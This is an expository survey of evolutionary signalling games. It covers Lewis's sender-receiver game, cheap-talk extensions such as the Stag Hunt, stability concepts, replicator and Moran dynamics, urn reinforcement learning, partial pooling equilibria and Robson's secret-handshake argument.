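# Do signals and strategies evolve together to a stable state? Evolutionary signalling games and their equilibria

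## What is an evolutionary signalling game, and what counts as a stable joint state?

Evolutionary signalling games are mathematical models of how communication can arise in a population that starts without a common code. Individuals meet, send signals, and act on the signals they receive. Rules of behaviour spread when they do better than average, either because their carriers leave more offspring or because others imitate them, so "evolution" here covers both genetic and cultural change. Selection acts simultaneously on which signals individuals send and how they respond to the signals they receive. Neither is much use without the other, and a signal has no meaning until the population uses it in a regular way. The main question is whether this joint process settles and, if it does, whether the population then communicates well, badly or not at all.

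The models grew out of a puzzle about language. If words get their meanings by convention, and people make conventions by agreement, then the first speakers must already have had a language in which to agree. W.V. Quine and others used this argument against the view that meaning rests on convention. David Lewis, Quine's student, replied in *Convention* (1969) that a convention doesn't need agreement. It is enough that everyone follows it and that nobody would gain by being the only one to stop.

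Lewis's players, however, are rational and rather well informed. They keep to a convention because its payoffs and each other's rationality are common knowledge (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end), and they find one because it stands out. In his example, someone who wants to warn later travellers about quicksand plants a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, takes up an objection of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that players may need some way of communicating before they could have so much common knowledge. Huttegger also objects that travellers have to see the scarecrow as standing for a person, perhaps themselves, before it warns them of anything. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden have defended Lewis by arguing that shared background information and shared habits of inference can replace the endless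 chain of knowledge. Huttegger replies by asking where those come from. The evolutionary models avoid this dispute, since their individuals need not even know that they are playing a game.

### A sender, a receiver and a state of the world

In Lewis's game, chance picks one of n states of the world. A sender sees the state and sends one of n signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks one of n acts. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver picks it, both players earn 1, and otherwise both earn nothing. The signals have no built-in meaning and the players want the same thing, so their only difficulty is coordinating on how to use the signals.

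With two equally likely states, the sender and receiver each have four possible rules. The table gives the average payoff from each pairing, which is the same for both players.

| Sender's rule | Act 1 on A, act 2 on B | Act 2 on A, act 1 on B | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
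| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis called a pairing that earns 1 a signalling system. In such a pairing, every state has its own signal and every signal leads to the right act. This game has two signalling systems, and a game with n states has n!. Swapping A and B throughout turns one signalling system into the other without changing the payoffs. Skyrms (2008) argues in *Signals* that this symmetry makes meaning in the game purely conventional. He also notes that in the pairings that earn 0, the signals carry as much information about the state and the coming act as they do in a signalling system, but the receiver always does the wrong thing. Success therefore requires the two rules to fit each other, as well as informative signals.

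In many populations the same individuals send on some occasions and receive on others. Theorists model this by symmetrising the game: each individual carries a sender rule s and a receiver rule r, and takes each role half the time. The pair (s, r) is a joint strategy. Writing u for the payoffs in the table, an individual with (s, r) who meets one with (s′, r′) earns on average

π((s, r), (s′, r′)) = ½ u(s, r′) + ½ u(s′, r).

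A sender rule assigns one of n signals to each of n states, so there are nⁿ sender rules. There are also nⁿ receiver rules, which gives n²ⁿ joint strategies, which is 16 for two states, 729 for three and 65,536 for four. With m signals instead of n, there are mⁿ × nᵐ joint strategies, as Pawlowitsch (2006) calculates in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*. An individual's sender rule does not constrain her receiver rule, so she may send A in state 1 and yet respond to A with act 2. Huttegger remarks that such an individual could not "talk to herself".

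### Messages before a base game

The other family of models has no hidden state. Two players send each other messages before playing an ordinary game, called the base game. *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games* (Banerjee and Weibull, 2000) describes the standard set-up, in which the players send their messages simultaneously, the messages arrive without error, and both players see both messages before choosing their moves. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they don't commit the players to any move and affect payoffs only through the moves that follow. The base game with a round of these messages added is called its cheap-talk extension.

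A joint strategy now consists of a message to send and a decision rule, which assigns a move to every pair of messages (one's own and the other player's). With M messages and k moves, there are M² message pairs and therefore M·k^(M²) joint strategies, or 32 when there are two messages and two moves. Many of these are duplicates, because a player who always sends A never uses the part of the rule that applies after sending B. Without the unused parts, the rule depends only on the other player's message, which leaves M·kᴹ joint strategies, or 8 with two messages and two moves.

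Banerjee and Weibull point out that the "messages" can be visible traits, such as feathers or clothes, as well as utterances, provided that individuals can tell them apart and base their behaviour on them. Saying that half the population sends A can then mean that half of its members wear A.

The examples below use the Stag Hunt as the base game. Two hunters who both hunt stag earn 2 each. A hunter who hunts hare earns 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag while the other hunts hare earns 0. Without messages, the players can settle on either of two conventions, all stag or all hare, and they each earn more with all stag.

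In an evolutionary signalling game, only the set of possible messages is given. The use of these messages has to evolve along with the responses to them, and it may fail to do so. Another body of theory takes a communication device, or the meanings of the messages, as given and works out what rational players could achieve with it.

### States that no mutant can improve on

The oldest test of whether a population is stable is to suppose that everyone in it follows one strategy, σ, and that a few individuals then switch to another, μ. Here π(σ, μ) is the payoff that σ earns against μ. Four conditions for stability are in common use.

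- σ is a Nash equilibrium strategy if π(σ, σ) ≥ π(μ, σ) for every μ. Nobody gains by switching alone.
- σ is a strict Nash equilibrium strategy if π(σ, σ) > π(μ, σ) for every μ other than σ. Anybody who switches alone loses.
- σ is evolutionarily stable if it is a Nash equilibrium strategy and, for every other μ with π(μ, σ) = π(σ, σ), also π(σ, μ) > π(μ, μ).
- σ is neutrally stable if it meets the same test with π(σ, μ) ≥ π(μ, μ).

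Every strict equilibrium strategy is evolutionarily stable, every evolutionarily stable strategy is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium strategy. None of the converses holds in general.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability in 1973 because, in biology, the Nash condition is too weak and strictness is too strong. Suppose two strategies, A and B, earn 0 in every meeting, except that two Bs earn 1 each when they meet. All-A is a Nash equilibrium, but a lone B does no worse than anyone else, so selection does not remove it, and once two Bs meet, they do better than the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses the Hawk-Dove game to show why strictness is too strong. The players contest a resource worth V, and an injury subtracts C, which is more than V. Two Hawks fight, two Doves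 share, and a Hawk takes everything from a Dove. If V is 2 and C is 4, Hawk and Dove both earn ½ against opponents who play Hawk half the time, so the even mixture cannot be strict. It still resists invasion, because it loses ½ against Hawks, who lose 1 against each other, and earns 1½ against Doves, who earn 1 against each other.

The definition of evolutionary stability above is equivalent to saying that, for every mutant, the incumbents earn strictly more than the mutant whenever its share of the population is small enough. In a neutrally stable population, no mutant that is rare enough earns more than the incumbents, but some may earn exactly as much. Chance alone then determines how common those mutants become, a process called drift.

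In the symmetrised Lewis game, evolutionary stability and strictness coincide, for a reason that Reinhard Selten found in 1980. Suppose the incumbents play (s, r), and some other sender rule s′ does as well against r as s does. Incumbents and mutants playing (s′, r) then all earn the same payoff, whichever type they meet, so the strict inequality required for evolutionary stability fails. The same argument works for a rival receiver rule, so an evolutionarily stable joint strategy must have no equally good alternative to either half. Karl Wärneryd showed in 1993 that only the signalling systems in Lewis's game meet this condition.

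The table shows how a poor equilibrium can be unstable. Suppose everyone always sends A and always does act 1. Everyone earns ½, and nobody gains by switching alone, since every sender rule earns ½ against a receiver who ignores signals. If a few individuals start playing a signalling system, they and the incumbents each earn ½ when they meet, but the newcomers earn 1 among themselves. All-A is therefore a Nash equilibrium but is not even neutrally stable. Other poor equilibria can be neutrally stable, notably those with partial pooling, where the signals distinguish only some states of the world.

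### What an unused message does to strictness

In the Stag Hunt without messages, all-stag is a strict equilibrium because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 2 to 1. Now suppose hunters can send message A or B before choosing, and everyone sends A and hunts stag whatever message arrives. Consider a mutant who also sends A and hunts stag on receiving A, but would hunt hare on receiving B. Nobody sends B, so the mutant always hunts stag and earns 2, like everyone else. The equilibrium is no longer strict because this deviation doesn't lower the mutant's payoff, even though everyone still hunts stag.

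It is not evolutionarily stable either, since incumbents and mutants both earn 2 whichever type they meet. It is neutrally stable, because 2 is the most that anyone can earn, and any mutant that earns 2 against the incumbents must be hunting stag with them, so the incumbents also earn 2 against the mutant. But the population can now drift, one individual at a time, from "stag after B" to "hare after B" and back. This drift doesn't affect payoffs until somebody sends B. An individual who sends B and hunts stag would earn 2 in the original population but 0 once everyone has drifted to "hare after B". Whether a new message can spread may therefore depend on a part of the joint strategy that selection has not acted on for a long time.

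Banerjee and Weibull prove a stronger result for the full form of the game, in which decision rules depend on both messages. If there are two or more messages, no strategy is evolutionarily stable. This is partly because the full form distinguishes strategies that always behave identically. For example, two individuals who both send A may differ only in what they would have done after sending B, which no opponent could observe. The reduced form removes such duplicates, and there an evolutionarily stable strategy can exist, but only if it sends every message with positive probability. No change of notation can remove the free responses to a message that nobody sends, because somebody may send it later.

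In cases like this, theorists often ask whether a set of strategies is stable, instead of a single strategy. Bernhard Thomas introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable set in the 1980s. It is a closed set of Nash equilibrium strategies such that, for each σ in the set and each nearby μ that does as well against σ as σ itself does, π(σ, μ) ≥ π(μ, μ), with strict inequality whenever μ lies outside the set. Drift may then move the population within the set, while selection works against mutants that would lead out of it.

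The strategies that always hunt stag when they meet their own kind form such a set in the two-message game. Let σ be one of them. Any μ that earns 2 against σ must hunt stag with it in every meeting, so σ also earns 2. Against itself, μ earns 2 if it belongs to the set and less if it does not. The outcome, stag-hunting, is stable together with a range of unspoken dispositions that all produce it.

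### Rules of motion

All these conditions are static. They apply to a population that has already arrived somewhere, and to find out how it might have got there one needs a rule for how the shares of the strategies change. The usual starting point is the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. If xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and x is the list of all the shares, then

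dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [π(i, x) − π(x, x)],

where π(i, x) is the average payoff to strategy i in the current population and π(x, x) is the average over everyone. A strategy that earns more than the average grows, in proportion to its advantage and to its present share. The equation fits asexual reproduction in a very large population. It also fits a simple kind of imitation, in which people compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and, if the other did better, switch with a probability proportional to the difference.

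In the Stag Hunt without messages, for example, if a share x of the population hunts stag, stag-hunters earn 2x and hare-hunters earn 1, and the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1). The population stops changing at x = 0, x = ½ and x = 1. It moves to all-stag from any starting point above ½ and to all-hare from any below ½. The starting points that lead to an outcome are its basin of attraction, and here the two basins are equally large. Because of the factor xᵢ, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so the equation on its own cannot introduce a new signal.

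Some signals pass between separate groups, as when one species signals to another. The two-population version therefore has one replicator equation for senders and one for receivers, and the payoff to a sender rule depends on the current mix of receivers, and vice versa. Each individual has either a sender rule or a receiver rule, so the joint state is a property of the two populations together. With three states, each population has 27 types, compared with 729 in the one-population version.

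With mutation, a small fraction of individuals switch to a randomly chosen strategy at every moment. Rare strategies gain a little from this, common ones lose a little, and none stays absent. In many games a tiny amount of mutation makes only a tiny difference, but it can matter more in signalling games. When several strategies earn the same, as all the responses to an unsent message do, the replicator equation does not change their relative shares, so the population can rest at any point along a line or surface. Even very weak mutation can move the population from such a point, and the rest point may disappear or become more stable. For this reason, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, treat the replicator equation as something to perturb before relying on its results.

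The Moran process assumes a finite population of N individuals instead of an infinite one. At each step everyone plays everyone else, one individual picked at random dies, and a newcomer copies the strategy of a member of the population. Members with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and a parameter sets how strongly payoffs count. A mutant that is neither better nor worse than the rest can take over the population by chance, with probability 1/N, and a slightly harmful one sometimes takes over too.

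Without mutation, the process ends once everyone plays the same strategy. With very rare mutation it never ends, but the population is uniform nearly all the time and occasionally jumps from one uniform state to another. The rate of each jump depends on how often the new strategy appears by mutation and on its chance of taking over. From these numbers we can calculate the long-run share of time the population spends in each state.

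### Four things "stable" can mean

A joint state may be stable in the sense that no mutant can gain in it. The Nash condition and its refinements each define this a little differently, and one can check it from the payoffs alone.

A joint state may also be asymptotically stable, meaning that a population pushed slightly away from it returns. Lyapunov stability is a weaker property, which requires only that the population stay close by. If the probabilities in a mixed strategy are read as shares of the population, then under the replicator dynamics an evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable and a neutrally stable one is Lyapunov stable. This link is the main reason biologists could work with the static conditions for so long. But it depends on the rule by which the population changes, and the replicator equation is only one of the candidates.

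A further question is whether most starting points lead to the state, that is, whether its basin of attraction is large. Resistance to mutants is very weak evidence of this. If the payoff for hare in the Stag Hunt without messages rises from 1 to 1.8, all-stag is still a strict equilibrium, evolutionarily stable and asymptotically stable. But stag-hunters now earn more than hare-hunters only if they make up over nine tenths of the population, so nine tenths of the possible starting points lead to hare. Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that students of animal signals have repeatedly shown that honest signalling cannot be invaded and then concluded that it was to be expected. Lewis's game always has several evolutionarily stable strategies, and Maynard Smith himself had warned that a game with several, or with none, calls for a study of "change as well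 as constancy".

Last, a state may be stable in the sense that the population spends most of its time there. This sense applies only when something, usually mutation in a finite population, keeps pushing the population out of whatever state it is in. The time spent in a state then depends on how easily the population enters it compared with how easily it leaves. A state can be stable in this sense without being a Nash equilibrium, if mutants can invade it but take a long time to succeed, and the population returns quickly afterwards.

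So whether signals and strategies evolve together to a stable state can have different answers for the same game, depending on which of these kinds of stability we mean. A biologist who wants to know why an existing alarm call persists often needs to show only that no mutant would do better and that the population returns to its state after small disturbances. To explain why the call exists in the first place, she also needs to know about basins of attraction, or how much time a small population spends in each state, and for that she has to specify a rule for how strategy frequencies change, a mutation rate and a population size.

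## Does a shared code evolve when sender and receiver want the same thing?

In Lewis's game neither player has any reason to mislead the other, so a conflict of interest can't explain a failure to evolve communication. The static theory gives some reason to expect communication to evolve. Wärneryd's result, that only the signalling systems are evolutionarily stable, applies to individuals who follow fixed rules. In 2000 Peter Trapa and Martin Nowak extended it to individuals who pick their signals and acts at random with fixed probabilities. If the numbers of states and signals differ, no single joint strategy is evolutionarily stable, but Gerhard Jäger found that sets of joint strategies can be. A joint strategy belongs to such a set exactly when it reliably conveys as many states as the number of signals allows. His result also covers states that differ in probability and signals that differ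 in cost.

In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", a probability so close to 1 that nobody could tell the difference. He took this back in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* (2010), after Huttegger and Pawlowitsch had proved that a population can settle on a poor code even when everyone's interests coincide.

### Why the average payoff never falls

Take separate populations of senders and receivers, and let W be the average payoff, which is the same in both. Let Sᵢ be what sender rule i earns against the current receivers and Rⱼ what receiver rule j earns against the current senders. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the shares of these rules, the replicator equation gives

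dW/dt = Σ xᵢ(Sᵢ − W)² + Σ yⱼ(Rⱼ − W)².

The first sum is the effect of senders moving to better rules, and the second is the effect of receivers doing so. Neither can be negative, since every term is a share times a square. Here a change that helps one side helps the other equally, whereas if the players' interests conflicted, senders could gain at the receivers' expense and W might fall. W therefore rises until all the rules still in use on each side earn the same. The population can't cycle, and it has to converge to some equilibrium.

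With two equally likely states, that equilibrium is almost always one of the two signalling systems. Let a be the share of senders who use the first code minus the share who use its mirror image, and let b be the same difference among receivers. The payoffs in the earlier table then give W = ½ + ½ab. Senders of the first code earn ½ + ½b, senders of the mirror code earn ½ − ½b, and senders who ignore the state earn ½. So a rises when b is positive and falls when b is negative, and b responds to a in the same way. Once a and b have the same sign, both move further from zero until everyone uses the same code.

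If a and b start with opposite signs, the senders move towards the code that most receivers understand, while the receivers move towards the code that most senders use. Once a or b changes sign, both move in the same direction. The population stalls only if a and b reach zero together. Huttegger proved for the one-population game that the starting points that don't lead to a signalling system have measure zero, so a randomly chosen start leads to one with probability one.

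### When one state is likelier than the other

Now suppose that state 1 occurs with probability 0.7 and state 2 with probability 0.3, and that half the senders always send A and the other half always send B. A receiver who always does act 1 earns 0.7 on average. One who does act 1 on A and act 2 on B is in effect choosing at random and earns 0.5. Responding to these uninformative signals therefore lowers the receiver's average earnings by 0.2, whereas with equally likely states both receivers earned 0.5.

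A receiver who gets B should do act 2 only if B is more likely to have come from state 2 than from state 1, that is, if

0.3 · P(B | state 2) > 0.7 · P(B | state 1).

Senders must therefore send B more than 7/3 times as often in state 2 as in state 1. Suppose a share f of them adopt the code "A in state 1, B in state 2", while the rest remain evenly split between always A and always B. Then P(B | state 2) is (1 + f)/2 and P(B | state 1) is (1 − f)/2, so the condition holds only if f is above 0.4. Below that share, receivers do best to ignore the signals. As long as all receivers ignore them, senders who use the code do no better than the others, so selection does not increase their share. More generally, if the more likely state has probability p, f must be above 2p − 1.

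A population in which everyone always sends A is much easier to invade. Nobody has heard B, so the first senders to use it for state 2 make it a perfect sign of that state, and receivers lose nothing by responding to it. The mixtures of always-A and always-B senders therefore form a line of equilibria that is stable in the middle and unstable at the ends.

Huttegger proved that whenever the two states differ in probability, a set of starting points of positive size leads to pooling of this kind. His simulations suggest that if one state is almost certain, this set is nearly as large as the basins of attraction of the signalling systems. But the loss is small in such cases. It is 0.01 if the likelier state has probability 0.99, compared with 0.3 in the example above. Skyrms adds that a rare state, such as the presence of a predator, may matter more than a common one. If the right response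 to state 2 in the example were worth 7/3 as much as the right response to state 1, the two states would count equally and the obstacle would disappear.

Signallers also do better if they tend to meet each other. Skyrms considers a single population with state probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Natives, who ignore signals, earn 0.8 on average. A signaller who meets a native earns 0.8 as a sender and 0.5 as a receiver, for an average of 0.65. Two signallers who meet earn 1 each. Let e be the degree of assortment, from 0 for random meeting to 1 when everyone meets only their own type. Skyrms finds that the most resistant pooling population becomes unstable when e is between 0.4 and 0.5. More assortment is needed when the state probabilities are more unequal, but some amount short of 1 is always enough.

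When receivers ignore signals, selection does not act on senders, so even very weak mutation moves the senders towards an even mixture of all the sender rules. This shrinks the line of pooling equilibria to a single point, whose stability depends on two opposing effects. Mutation among receivers keeps a few of them responding to signals, so selection favours senders who use whichever code more of those receivers understand, while mutation among senders pulls them back to the even mixture.

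The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of the receivers' mutation rate δ to the senders' mutation rate ε. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, first analyse a reduced game with two sender rules and three receiver rules. Pooling is unstable there, and almost every start leads to signalling, if δ/ε is greater than (2p − 1)², or 0.16 when p is 0.7. With all four rules on each side, the same kind of calculation gives a higher threshold,

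δ/ε > 4(2p − 1)² / [1 + (2p − 1)²].

This is about 0.55 when p is 0.7, so equal mutation rates are enough to destabilise pooling. When p is 0.9, it is about 1.56, and equal rates are not enough. The formula agrees with Skyrms's figures for the full game, in which pooling becomes stable at a value of p between 0.78 and 0.79 if the rates are equal, and is never stable if receivers mutate twice as often as senders. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger and colleagues treat equal rates as sufficient, which is true of the reduced game but not of the full one.

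Whether a code evolves also depends on how quickly each side adapts. Brusse and Bruner (2017), in *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated the biased game without mutation and slowed either the senders or the receivers to a half or a tenth of the normal speed. Signalling became more common when the receivers were slowed and rarer when the senders were. If receivers adapt quickly while few senders use a code, the receivers all settle on the act that suits the more likely state, and senders lose their reason to signal. If receivers adapt slowly, senders have time to find the code that best fits the initial mixture of receivers, who then adapt to that code. A high mutation rate among receivers similarly helps by keeping them varied while the senders adjust.

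Brusse and Bruner also gave receivers a third act that gives a modest payoff H in every state, like a hedgehog rolling into a ball whatever the threat. When the states are equally likely, some populations start to settle on this safe act instead of signalling once H exceeds 0.5, the payoff from guessing. For such values of H, a moderate bias towards one state no longer hinders signalling, which is most frequent when the probability of the likelier state equals H.

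### Synonyms and a bottleneck among three states

In 1999, Nowak and David Krakauer simulated populations that developed a common code but used one signal for several things and left other signals unused. They conjectured that such codes could be evolutionarily stable. Trapa and Nowak's theorem rules this out, but Pawlowitsch explained the simulation results by showing that some ambiguous codes are neutrally stable. Wärneryd had not found these codes because he considered only uniform populations, and they are stable only in populations with a mixture of types.

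In one example with three equally likely states and three signals, senders send A in both state 1 and state 2. In state 3, half of them send B and half send C. Receivers respond to B and C with act 3, but when they get A, half do act 1 and half do act 2. B and C are therefore synonyms for state 3, while A is a bottleneck because it is used for two states. The players always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other two, so their average payoff is 2/3.

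The obvious improvement is to keep B for state 3 and use C for state 2. A mutant sender who does this fails in state 2, because native receivers take C to mean state 3. She still succeeds in state 3, and half the time in state 1, so she earns ½. A mutant receiver who does act 1 on A, act 2 on C and act 3 on B always succeeds in state 1, always fails in state 2, and fails in state 3 whenever a native sends C, so he also earns ½. The two mutants would earn 1 together, but selection removes them because they nearly always meet natives while they are rare.

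If all the native senders used B for state 3 and all the native receivers responded to A with act 1, the same mutants would earn 2/3 with natives, as much as natives earn with each other, and 1 among themselves, so they would take over. The mixture of synonyms therefore protects the code, because it leaves no signal free for a better use.

The shares of the two synonyms and of the two responses to A can take any values, so these partial pooling equilibria form a square. Its corners are unstable, but Huttegger and Pawlowitsch independently proved that the rest of the square still attracts a set of starting points of positive size, and that the same happens with any larger number of states. In *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009) simulated the replicator dynamics with three equally likely states. About 4.7% of random starts ended in partial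 pooling and the rest in signalling systems. None ended in complete pooling, which would give an average payoff of 1/3.

Pawlowitsch also worked out exactly how ambiguous a neutrally stable code can be. Several states may share a signal, and several signals may stand for one state. But two signals may not both stand for the same two states, and no signal may go unused while there is a state that receivers never infer. With n states and n signals, these conditions allow a code in which n − 1 signals stand for one state and the remaining signal stands for all the others. Hofbauer and Huttegger note that such codes are stable in the same way as the three-state one, although the players succeed only 2/n of the time. With ten states that is 20%, compared with 10% for a receiver who ignored all signals.

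Partial pooling is also fragile because all points of the square have the same payoff, so nothing opposes drift within it. Huttegger points out that a series of small accidents may carry the population to a corner, where a signalling system can invade. Mutation has a more systematic effect, collapsing the square to a point near its centre. Huttegger and colleagues analysed a case with a 1% mutation rate and found this point unstable. Their simulations with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1% always ended close to a signalling system.

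But the escape can be slow. The calculated growth rates imply that a small deviation from the partial pooling point takes over 200 units of model time to double, compared with about 1.4 units for a deviation from the pooling point of the two-state game at the same mutation rate.

In *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015), Hofbauer and Huttegger then analysed the three-state game mathematically, simplifying it by tracking the probability of each signal in each state, and of each act after each signal, instead of the shares of all 27 rules on each side. Without mutation, the game's equilibria have payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/2 or 1/3. With weak mutation, every rest point they found near an equilibrium with a payoff below 1 was unstable when neither mutation rate was more than twice the other. Outside this range, further rest points appear near some of the equilibria with a payoff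 of 2/3, but the symmetric partial pooling point remains unstable at any ratio. They could not prove that they had found all the rest points, and they did not treat more than three states. The evidence that mutation rescues communication is therefore good for three equally likely states. For two states, whether it does so depends on the bias and the ratio of the mutation rates.

### Finite populations and noisy imitation

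In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually leaves all senders with the same strategy and all receivers with the same strategy. This removes the mixtures that let partial pooling persist in an infinite population, but it can also leave the population stuck in a bad state before selection can improve it. Huttegger and colleagues simulated the three-state game with a Moran process in which the chance of reproducing was proportional to payoff. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a signalling system or, with mutation, close to one.

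| Senders and receivers (number of each) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

In the smallest populations, each of the 27 rules starts with about four carriers on average, so a useful rule can easily die out by chance. Mutation brings lost rules back, but it also lowers payoffs because some individuals are always trying other rules. Populations near a signalling system had an average payoff of about 0.98 with 1% mutation and about 0.90 with 5%. With two equally likely states, populations of 1,000 reached a signalling system more than 98% of the time even without mutation.

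Pawlowitsch reached a more favourable conclusion about finite populations in 2007. She assumed weak selection, so that payoffs only slightly influence who reproduces, and asked which uniform populations resist every mutant, meaning that no mutant has a better chance of taking over than the 1/N chance of a neutral one. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, by Huttegger and colleagues, reports that only the perfectly informative codes pass this test. This is consistent with the 41.4% in the table, because a small population may well get stuck with a code that fails the test and cannot leave it without mutation. Her result implies that once mutations occur in such a population, some mutants are more likely to take over than a neutral one would be.

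Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, calculated which codes a population uses in the long run if mutation never stops. At each step, some individuals reconsider their joint strategy. Each of them usually copies one of the current highest earners, but with a small probability switches at random to a strategy that is the same as, or similar to, their current one. As this probability approaches zero, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same efficient code, meaning one that conveys as many states of the world as the number of signals allows. They prove this by counting the mutations needed to pass from one uniform population to another, and showing that routes to efficient codes need fewer in total. The population spends some time using each efficient code, so its language keeps changing over the long run, which Fox and colleagues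 compare to linguistic drift.

This is the strongest positive result for the Lewis game, since it holds for any number of states and signals. But it assumes equally likely states, and it describes the limit of very rare mutation over unlimited time. The rarer mutations are, the longer the population may have to wait for one that improves its code, and the theorem sets no bound on that wait.

### Learning from urns

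Two individuals who meet repeatedly may also build up a code by trial and error, without any selection among rules. In Skyrms's model, the sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with one ball for each act. When a state occurs, the sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the signal shown on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the act shown on it. Both put their balls back, and each adds another of the same kind only if the act was right for the state. The players don't need to know how the game works, or even that another player exists.

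With two equally likely states, the sender and receiver succeed half the time at first. Suppose state 1 occurs, the sender draws A and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. Their chance of success when state 1 next occurs is ⅔ · ⅔ + ⅓ · ½, or about 0.61. In state 2 their chance falls to about 0.42, because the receiver now tends to respond to A with act 1. The average across the two states is 37/72, slightly more than one half.

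Raffaele Argiento, Robin Pemantle, Skyrms and Stanislav Volkov proved in 2009 that this small advantage is enough for the players to reach a signalling system with probability 1 when there are two equally likely states. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still uses the two-state urn game as the "atomic" case from which to study signals made up of parts. *The rise and evolution of a referential code in populations of bee-like agents* (2026) places iterated learning alongside evolution and reinforcement as a route to a code. In iterated learning, each generation learns the code from the one before, and the code gains structure as it is passed down.

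With more states, a perfect code is no longer certain to evolve. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the expected payoff still rises on average and converges for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. The possible outcomes can be drawn as a graph, with a line between a state and a signal if the players go on using that signal successfully for that state forever. The lines divide the states and signals into separate groups. They also showed that learning has a positive probability of producing any pattern in which every state and signal has at least one line and each group contains only one state or only one signal.

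A signalling system fits this description, since each of its groups is a single state with a single signal. The three-state code with two synonyms for state 3 and one shared signal for states 1 and 2 also fits. The long-run success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states, which is again 2/3 for this three-state code.

The theorem shows only that the probability of such an outcome is above zero. But a pair of urn learners who reach it are less likely to leave it than a population is. Balls accumulate for the signals and acts that have worked, so each further success changes the probabilities less. The combinations that would make up a better code succeed only finitely many times, and the basic urn model has no mutation to reintroduce them.

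## Can a new signal move a population out of an inefficient convention?

In Lewis's game, a population does badly when it has no code or a poor one. In other games, a population can coordinate perfectly and still do badly because it has settled on the worse of two conventions. Take a base game with two moves, GOOD and BAD. Two players earn 2 each if both choose GOOD, 1 each if both choose BAD, and nothing if their moves differ. If everybody plays BAD, a lone player who switches to GOOD drops from 1 to 0. If a share x of the population plays GOOD, GOOD earns 2x on average and BAD earns 1 − x, so GOOD earns more only when x is above one third, and a smaller group of GOOD players dies out.

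Adding cheap talk doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If everyone else ignores messages and plays BAD, nobody can do better than playing BAD too. But the equilibrium is no longer strict, so selection may move the population away from it.

### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, described a mutant that could do this. Suppose every resident sends A and plays BAD whatever message arrives. The mutant sends B. It plays BAD with anyone who sends A and GOOD with anyone who sends B. There are three kinds of meeting:

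- Two residents play BAD and earn 1 each.
- A resident and a mutant also play BAD and earn 1 each.
- Two mutants play GOOD and earn 2 each.

If mutants make up a share ε of the population, residents earn 1 on average and mutants earn 1 + ε. The mutants have an advantage however rare they are, and this advantage grows as they spread, until everyone sends B and plays GOOD. Without messages, the pioneers needed a third of the population because they played GOOD with everyone. The signal lets mutants follow the old convention with residents and the better one with each other, which is why Robson called it a secret handshake.

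The argument applies to any game with several evolutionarily stable strategies that earn different payoffs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the handshake brings only temporary cooperation. The argument also depends on what residents can perceive. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, points out that Robson's residents can tell mutants from each other or from themselves only by their moves, so they can't treat a stranger's signal differently. Schlag also notes that if every new group of mutants may bring its own signal, the number of types can grow without limit.

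### How residents can block it

Now residents can see the new message, B. They all still send A and play BAD with each other, but a share g would answer B with GOOD and the rest with BAD. The table compares what a lone individual who sends B would earn among them with the residents' payoff of 1.

| Residents who answer B with GOOD (g) | B-sender plays BAD | B-sender plays GOOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
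| One third | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One half | 1/2 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 2 |

The first row covers Robson's mutant, for which sending B costs nothing. For any g strictly between 0 and ½, sending B lowers a mutant's earnings whichever move it makes, and the loss is greatest when g is one third. At that value, mutants outearn the average resident only if they make up more than a fifth of the population. Economists say that such residents "punish" the new message, though the residents need not intend any harm. They respond to B in different ways, so no sender can match them all.

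Residents of a uniform population cannot disagree in this way, which explains a result that Karl Wärneryd proved in 1991. He considered only pure strategies, so all residents send the same message and respond identically to any other. If they would answer B with BAD, the handshake works. If they would answer B with GOOD, a mutant can send B, play GOOD and earn 2 straight away. A pure joint strategy in this game is therefore neutrally stable only if it earns 2.

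The result depends on having just two conventions. Suppose there are three, worth 3, 2 and 1, and the residents follow the middle one. They can answer an unfamiliar message with the move from the worst convention. A mutant who sends that message earns at most 1 from a resident, instead of 2, so even a uniform population can resist invasion. Schlag reports that Wärneryd knew of this limit.

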